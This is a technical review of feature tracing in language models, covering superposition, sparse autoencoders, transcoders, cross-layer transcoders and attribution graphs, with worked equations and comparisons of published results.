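# Tracing sparse features through language models: methods, findings and limits

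## What does it mean to trace a language model feature by feature?

Feature tracing is a way of explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Researchers split the model's internal activity into many small units, called features, and work out which features influenced which others between the prompt and the predicted word. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes work in this field as a cycle in which researchers take the network apart, propose what each part does, test the proposal against the model's behaviour, and revise it if it fails.

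Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trace a simple case in *Circuit Tracing*. They gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their trace has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word feed features that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym, and those feed a feature that promotes the output "DAG".

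### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a score for every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, the standard design since 2017.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

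Attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head adds to that position the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one over the current position and all earlier ones. They come from attention scores,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

which a softmax function turns into weights ($d_h$ is the head's internal dimension). So a head has a QK part, which decides where to look, and an OV part, which decides what to copy. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". At the last token, the QK part of certain heads puts a high weight on "Sally", and their OV part copies over information that makes "Sally" the likely next word.

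The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. In the basic design, neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds its output vector to the stream in proportion:

$$n_u = g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(x_i) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u .$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as

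$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big).$$

Tracing depends on this additivity, because it gives each component a definite direct contribution to the output and to later components. If one component writes a vector and a later one reads along another, the dot product of the two vectors gives the strength of the connection between the components, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. But the model rescales the stream before each part reads it, so the split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant for the given prompt.

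### Layers, heads and neurons

The coarsest traces use whole layers and heads as their units. These units are few and are the model's own parts, and tracing them can be informative. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with attention layers but no MLPs, and found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. But we can learn that a head matters on a prompt without learning what information it carried. And as Ameisen and colleagues point out, a large component has many unrelated roles across different texts, so its role on one prompt is a poor guide to its role on the next.

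The next smaller unit is the neuron. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful on their own, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would break that. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get a model with identical behaviour. Tracing neurons also needs no second network and introduces no approximation.

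Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. When a neuron like this appears in a trace, its label does not show which of these things it is responding to.

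### Superposition

Researchers began looking for units other than neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all values a layer's activations can take. A space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than $m$ concepts, some directions must overlap, and measuring activity along one of them also picks up some of the others. The overlap does little harm if the concepts are rarely active together.

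Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which three vectors of length one represent three concepts. The vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If one concept is active with strength $t$, reading along its own direction gives $t$ and reading along each of the other two gives $-t/2$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active. If all three are active equally, the vectors cancel to zero, which is the same result as when no concept is active.

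Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them. A layer with two neurons could store two concepts at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also give an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron without any superposition. Imagine four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The same researchers trained models so sparse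 that only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons.

The hypothesis is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

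### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, one has to find the directions from the activations alone. The basic tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions:

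$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction (a vector of length one), and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with total feature activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at one token position. They penalise the sum of feature activations instead of the number of active features because that number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training.

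The three directions in the plane show what the penalty does. Let

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad d_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),$$

set the offsets to zero, and take the activation $x = (1.5,\ 0.87)$. The activations $(2, 1, 0)$ rebuild it, since $2d_1 + d_2 = x$. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three activations changes nothing, and $(3, 2, 1)$ rebuilds $x$ just as well. Reconstruction alone cannot choose between them. The penalty can: it is $3\lambda$ for the first and $6\lambda$ for the second. Every point in the plane lies on one of the three directions or between two neighbouring ones, so two active features are always enough.

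Finding these activations is harder than checking them. An encoder that takes the dot product of $x$ with each of the three directions gets 1.5, 0 and $-1.5$. After the ReLU, only the first feature remains, at 1.5 instead of 2. The second is lost because its overlap with the first cancels it. Different encoder weights fix this case. For example, weights of $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ for the first feature give the correct value of 2. But the same weights give 1 for the mirror-image activation $2d_1 + d_3$, where the correct value is also 2. No single set of encoder weights gets every pair right, so an SAE can leave an error even when it has found exactly the right directions.

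Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. One of the 4,096 features they studied most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so tracing neurons would not have revealed it. The researchers chose this example partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, and most features are harder to check.

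Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they describe the model less directly. They come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has to be trained and leaves part of every activation unexplained. The number of features is also a choice. For the same 512 neurons, the researchers trained SAEs with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features, and they found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working.

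### Features at one position, and pairs of features

A feature such as "Arabic script" can be active anywhere in any text, but a trace of one prompt has to specify the token where the feature is active and how strongly. In the acronym example, it matters that the feature for "Digital" is active at the word "Digital" and that the feature for the output "DAG" is active at the end. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give every active feature a separate node at each position where it is active. The resulting trace describes only that prompt and shows the order of the steps and where each one happens. It gets very large, because their models have on the order of a hundred active features per position, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections.

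These traces take the attention weights as given. For "Aunt Sally" they show "Sally" features at the earlier token feeding the output "Sally", which amounts to the statement that the model looked at "Sally" and copied it. They do not show why it looked there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, go one level finer, to pairs of features inside one attention head. The attention score multiplies the stream at one position with the stream at another, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

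$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{a,b} f_a f_b \; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms for offsets and errors},$$

with feature $a$ active at position $i$ and feature $b$ at position $j$. Large terms point to the reason for the look. The price is again in numbers, since a hundred active features at each position make ten thousand pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions.

### Representing and computing

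An SAE shows what a model represents at some point in its processing, but not how the model computes one representation from another. Suppose a feature for Michael Jordan is active in an early layer and a feature for basketball in a later one. The first may have caused the second, or other words in the prompt may have activated each separately. Finding out requires following the path between them through attention heads and MLPs, and the MLPs' nonlinearity makes that hard with SAE features alone. Transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, are one way to address this difficulty.

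The distinction between information being present in a model and the model using it is older than SAEs. Researchers have long trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read some property off a model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí note that a successful probe shows that the information is present without showing how the model uses it. Shi and colleagues expand this point into a scale of six claims about a feature. The weakest is that the activations carry some information about it. Stronger claims are that researchers can read its value accurately, that they have found its actual direction, and that the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The strongest two are that changing the feature changes behaviour along the expected path, and that the feature-based explanation correctly predicts new cases.

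In the basic causal test, researchers change a feature's activation in the running model, let the rest of the forward pass continue, and compare the output with their prediction. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero throughout a text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that fit their interpretation of the feature. Such effects are stronger evidence than a correlation because the SAE's training never involved the feature's effect on the output. A weak effect is harder to interpret because other parts of the model can make up for the change. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the model from completing "Aunt Sally", but needed fewer than half as many once they prevented the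 remaining heads from shifting their attention in response.

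## How are features put into a form that can be traced?

Suppose one SAE has found a feature in the residual stream just before an MLP, and another has found a feature in the MLP's output. Tracing requires a number for how strongly the first drives the second, and the MLP makes that number hard to pin down. If the first feature writes along direction $d_s$ and the second reads along $e_t$, a small increase in the first changes the second's input at the rate

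$$\sum_u (e_t \cdot w^{\text{out}}_u)\; g'(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x)\; (w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot d_s),$$

with one term for each neuron $u$. The first and last factors are fixed, but the slope $g'$ in the middle depends on everything else in the stream.

One feature's effect on another through ReLU neurons can depend on the other features in the text, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the first feature raises the input of both neurons by 1. Each unit of the first neuron's output raises the second feature by 1, and each unit of the second neuron's output lowers it by 1. In one text, other features set the neurons' inputs to 2 and $-3$, so only the first neuron is on and the effect is $+1$. In another text, they set the inputs to $-3$ and 2, so only the second neuron is on and the effect is $-1$. No single number describes the connection in both texts, and the average of the two effects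 is zero.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If researchers follow all of the neurons, the circuit is too large to read. If they instead measure the effect on one input, they can't tell whether what they find also holds for other inputs.

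### Predicting the MLP instead of describing it

Dunefsky and colleagues' solution was the transcoder. Its equations are almost those of an SAE:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. The result is a wide substitute for the MLP in which only a few features are active at a time.

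Each feature in the substitute reads one fixed direction and writes another. If feature $s$ in an early layer writes $d_s$ and feature $t$ in a later layer reads $e_t$, the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ through the residual stream is

$$z_s(x)\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second, a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. Contributions through attention heads have the same form if the attention weights are held fixed, with the heads' OV matrices between the two directions.

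In the two-neuron example, a transcoder could use a separate feature for each context, one that raises the target and one that lowers it. The effect still depends on context, but a researcher can now see that dependence by looking up which features are active.

This convenience is of little use if transcoders copy the MLP badly, and studies disagree on how well they do. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 and small models from the Pythia family. Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found that putting transcoders into Google's Gemma 2 2B damaged its predictions more than putting in SAEs trained on the MLP outputs at the same L0. They could not say why. Transcoders might scale worse to larger models or to newer MLP designs, the activation function or other training details might favour SAEs, or one of the two teams might have made an error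 in its code.

The comparison is also a little unfair to transcoders. An SAE on the MLP's output reconstructs an output it is given, while a transcoder has to compute that output from the MLP's input. Even a perfect SAE at that location would not explain how the MLP computes its output.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its output vectors had a 53% higher average similarity to the true ones. But an MLP of this kind already has nearly the form of a transcoder, so the result shows what transcoders can do under good conditions and doesn't settle how the two methods compare on Gemma 2.

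### The cross-layer transcoder

Another weakness of per-layer transcoders is that they need a separate feature each time a model writes the same information again, which models often do. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each part of the model rescales the stream before reading it. An early layer's output therefore fades unless later layers strengthen it.

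Ameisen and colleagues saw this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, their trace contained a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features. If the transcoder at any of those layers had missed its Copenhagen feature, they could not have followed the path further back.

They built most of their traces with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the MLP there. Then

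$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

So the reconstruction of the tenth MLP's output adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. Training covers all $L$ layers at once and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\, a^\ell_i\big),$$

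where $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose.

The JumpReLU and the tanh both address shrinkage, a defect of the older recipe in which a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations weakens features that should be active. If a feature's correct activation is 2, minimising $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$ gives $a = 2 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the feature settles at 1.8. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1 (it is about 0.1 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3). A strong feature therefore incurs a penalty close to $\lambda$ whatever its exact value, and weakening it slightly barely reduces that penalty. The decoder's length appears inside the tanh because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving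 the activations and doubling the decoders, which leaves the output unchanged.

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.9 gives 0 and an input of 1.1 gives 1.1. A ReLU shifted to turn on at the same point would give only 0.1 for the second input. JumpReLU's threshold thus determines whether a feature is active but not how strongly. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually has no effect on the output and so provides no gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the function for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* and used an approximate gradient to train the threshold.

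The penalty also favors merging repeated features. All of a feature's decoders are inside one tanh, so a feature that writes to seven layers adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, while seven separate features that do the same work can add nearly $7\lambda$. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT merged the whole chain into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. Shorter paths are easier to read, but a CLT may reach the right output by a route that the model doesn't take.

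### How close the copies come

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The table gives the figures for the largest CLT on each model. The error is the squared reconstruction error as a share of the total, averaged over layers.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
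| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |

An L0 of 88 means that fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a typical position. For Haiku, the error is almost twice as high, even with three times as many features in total and more of them active. The researchers partly chose the L0 values, aiming for the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this range gave readable traces.

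Reconstruction error measures how closely the CLT reproduces each layer's MLP output when given correct inputs. A harder test is to replace all the MLPs with the CLT at once and run this replacement model by itself. Errors in early layers then change the inputs to later ones, and the CLT has to handle activations unlike those it was trained on. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts.

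That figure depends on how the researchers picked the prompts. They took random short passages from the non-book parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, on which agreement would probably have been higher. It also removes every token the model got wrong, so we can't tell from the 50% whether the replacement makes the same mistakes.

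In the same test, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, and both did better than the model's own neurons with the weak ones set to zero. Their advantage over neurons no longer looks secure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output. The neurons then matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still had lower reconstruction error.

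### Cheaper and simpler variants

A CLT's decoders take up most of its memory. For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of decoders, while per-layer transcoders need $L$. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and about one billion weights. A CLT for this model with 65,536 features per layer has about 18 billion decoder weights.

Several laboratories therefore tested whether something smaller would work. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint study, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues). Four teams divided eleven types of transcoder among themselves, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). They worked mainly on GPT-2 and repeated some of the tests on Llama 3.2 1B.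 Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that runs through features rather than reconstruction errors.

CLTs generally performed better than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. The difference was not large, and per-layer transcoders can be trained a few layers at a time, which is a practical advantage. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute and found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others.

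A skip transcoder adds a linear term to an ordinary transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x .$$

The skip term is based on the idea that part of what an MLP does is nearly linear, so one matrix can handle that part without using up features. On GPT-2, adding the term lowered the reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues suspect that the matrix also passes along the errors of earlier layers. Everything the skip term contributes affects the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features can raise the replacement score.

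In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for skip connections on Google's Gemma 3 models. The connections reduced both the error and the number of features needed to account for a given share of a trace. But the number of features is a different measure from the replacement score, and the published comparison uses a single prompt, again an acronym. This finding and the less favourable one can both be true, because a trace can concentrate its influence in fewer features while errors still account for a good part of the total.

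Incremental CLTs also save computation by letting all features that write to a layer share its decoders. They can do this because each feature has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, and its activation at a given layer is the running sum of its encoders' contributions up to that point. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as per-layer transcoders of the same size. With a skip connection, they performed about as well as CLTs.

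The activation function mattered less. JumpReLU was slightly ahead for CLTs but needs careful tuning, and bad settings leave many dead features, which never activate. TopK keeps the $K$ strongest features and zeroes the rest. It is easier to use and lets researchers set the sparsity directly, but it can also leave many dead features. The teams got the best results by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as they wanted in the final trace, then removing the unimportant ones.

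They also tried to train for the goal more directly, by continuing to train skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The reconstruction error hardly changed, and the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a replacement model can get better at imitating the output while its features account for slightly less of the path to it. The teams did not pursue this further, and they acknowledge that a heavier weight on reconstruction might have helped. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried optimising the replacement score itself and got unstable, noisy results.

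Training also requires a lot of storage, because researchers usually record a model's activations first and shuffle them so that each training batch mixes tokens from many texts. Storing the activations for one billion tokens from all layers of Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130 terabytes. Findings differ on whether shuffling is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without it gave significantly worse results, while the joint study found that it made training less stable but did little harm to the final transcoder. If the joint study is right, small groups can compute activations during training and store almost nothing.

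### Transforms in place of directions

All of these variants still assume that a feature writes along a fixed direction, so they can need many features to represent a simple computation. For example, an MLP might use one matrix to turn the direction for any country into the direction for its capital. A transcoder would need a separate feature for every country, because no feature can write two different capitals.

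Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose to use such matrices as the units. They replace the MLP with

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The activation function $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active, much as it does for a transcoder feature. An active transform multiplies the stream by the matrix $U_t V_t$, so its output depends on what it reads from the stream. To save parameters, each matrix has low rank, meaning that its outputs span only a limited number of dimensions. Of the mixtures tested, the best had many transforms of rank 32 and progressively fewer of higher rank, up to 512.

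On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures gave lower error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. On the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were closer to the real MLP's than the transcoders' were, and the transcoders got worse on this measure as they grew. Part of the reason is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while a single transform can respond in hundreds.

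For the same reason, comparisons at equal L0 make the mixtures look better than they are. One active transform counts as one unit even if it is a matrix of rank 512, which is harder to describe than one direction. A transform also has no fixed output direction to connect to later features, so Lindsey, Chen and colleagues use SAE features as the nodes of their traces and label each connection with the transforms that carried it. Some labels made sense, but others added nothing, such as a "France" transform that carried a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Many connections also ran through transforms for common words like "is". The team presents the method as preliminary. Oldfield and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar design, in which the matrices have full rank but share parameters.

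### What outsiders can use

Anthropic has not released its CLTs for Claude, but as of late 2026, researchers elsewhere can trace a fair number of open models. The main program is circuit-tracer, which Anthropic's fellows first released in 2025. Given a model with trained transcoders, it computes the trace for a prompt, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test the result. The smaller models run on a free cloud GPU, and the website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without installation.

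The largest set of trained transcoders is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025. It includes transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but CLTs for only the two smallest models. To make training even those CLTs practical, McDougall and colleagues started from trained single-layer transcoders. They went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a feature, they ruled out its closest matches in later layers so that the CLT would not start with many copies of the same feature.

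The table combines their release with the transcoders listed for version 0.5.0 of PyPI's *circuit-tracer* package. Model sizes are in parameters.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | yes | none listed |

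Anyone who needs a CLT for another model can train one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. EleutherAI's library clt-training computes activations during training and suits groups with few chips. CLT-Forge, which Draye and colleagues released in 2026, stores activations in compressed form. Compression cut the storage for a run on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to around 4. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report that CLTs trained with the library on this model and on GPT-2 capture roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

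## How is the path from prompt to output computed?

The most direct way to learn whether a feature mattered on a prompt is to change the feature, run the model again and compare the outputs. But a 20-token prompt can have about 2,000 active features, so testing each one would take about 2,000 runs, and testing every pair would take millions. Researchers therefore rely on gradients, because one backward pass through the model gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature.

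### Estimating effects with gradients

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to trace SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The researchers trained SAEs on each layer's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. These SAEs missed 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers kept the missing part as error nodes, so the features and errors together still add up to the model's real activations.

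Their main test was subject-verb agreement. They paired prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the output by a number $m$, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose a feature has activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second. Its effect is the change in $m$ when researchers run the first prompt but set the activation to $a'$. The gradient estimate of this effect is

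$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature and every error node.

The estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, with $a = 0$ and $a' = 3$. The true effect is 2, but the slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so the estimate is also zero. A better method averages the slope over several points between $a$ and $a'$. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3), the slope is 1 at seven of them and 0 at three, which gives an estimate of $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used the ten-point average.

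They then kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and estimated the edges between them in a similar way. To check a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node at its average. If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3, its faithfulness is 0.5.

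Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. This comparison favors the features because some of the nodes were error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. When the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed. They also left the first two layers out of the test because early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different ones.

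The circuit that the researchers interpreted was much less faithful. It covered sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the performance they set out to explain. Its algorithm is still sensible. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

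### Making the model linear for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues change the model so that every direct effect is linear on a given prompt, which lets them compute the effects between features exactly instead of estimating them. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and outputs, and whose edges are direct linear effects.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. Then they replace each MLP with transcoder features. The features do not rebuild the MLP's output exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as a constant. If an MLP wrote $(2.0,\ 1.0)$ at some position and the features add up to $(1.8,\ 1.1)$, the error is $(0.2,\ -0.1)$. The error at each layer and token position becomes a node in the graph.

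The two remaining nonlinear parts are the attention weights and the rescaling of the stream before each layer. The researchers freeze both at their values from the original run, so an attention head just multiplies its input by fixed matrices.

The resulting local replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and outputs on the chosen prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the recorded errors would fully correct the output of even useless transcoders. The recorded errors and attention weights would be wrong on any other prompt.

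In this model, the stream at any point is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and errors, after fixed matrices have carried each of them there. A feature takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. So the input $h_t$ to feature $t$, before its activation function, splits into one term per earlier node:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

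plus a fixed offset in transcoders that have one. Each term is the weight of an edge. If $t$ receives edges of 3, 2 and $-1$, its input is 4. The only nonlinearity left is the activation function that turns this input into the feature's activation.

### The weight of an edge

Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\; e_t .$$

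Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The encoder vector $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. The frozen Jacobian $J_\ell$ maps a vector through the frozen model, from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's, because a CLT feature can write to all of these layers. With a per-layer transcoder, only the term for the source's layer remains.

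The Jacobian adds up all the routes between the two places that don't pass through an MLP. At each layer, a vector can stay where it is in the residual stream, or a head can move it to a later token, multiplying it by the attention weight and the OV matrix. MLPs are excluded because the features that replace them have their own nodes and edges.

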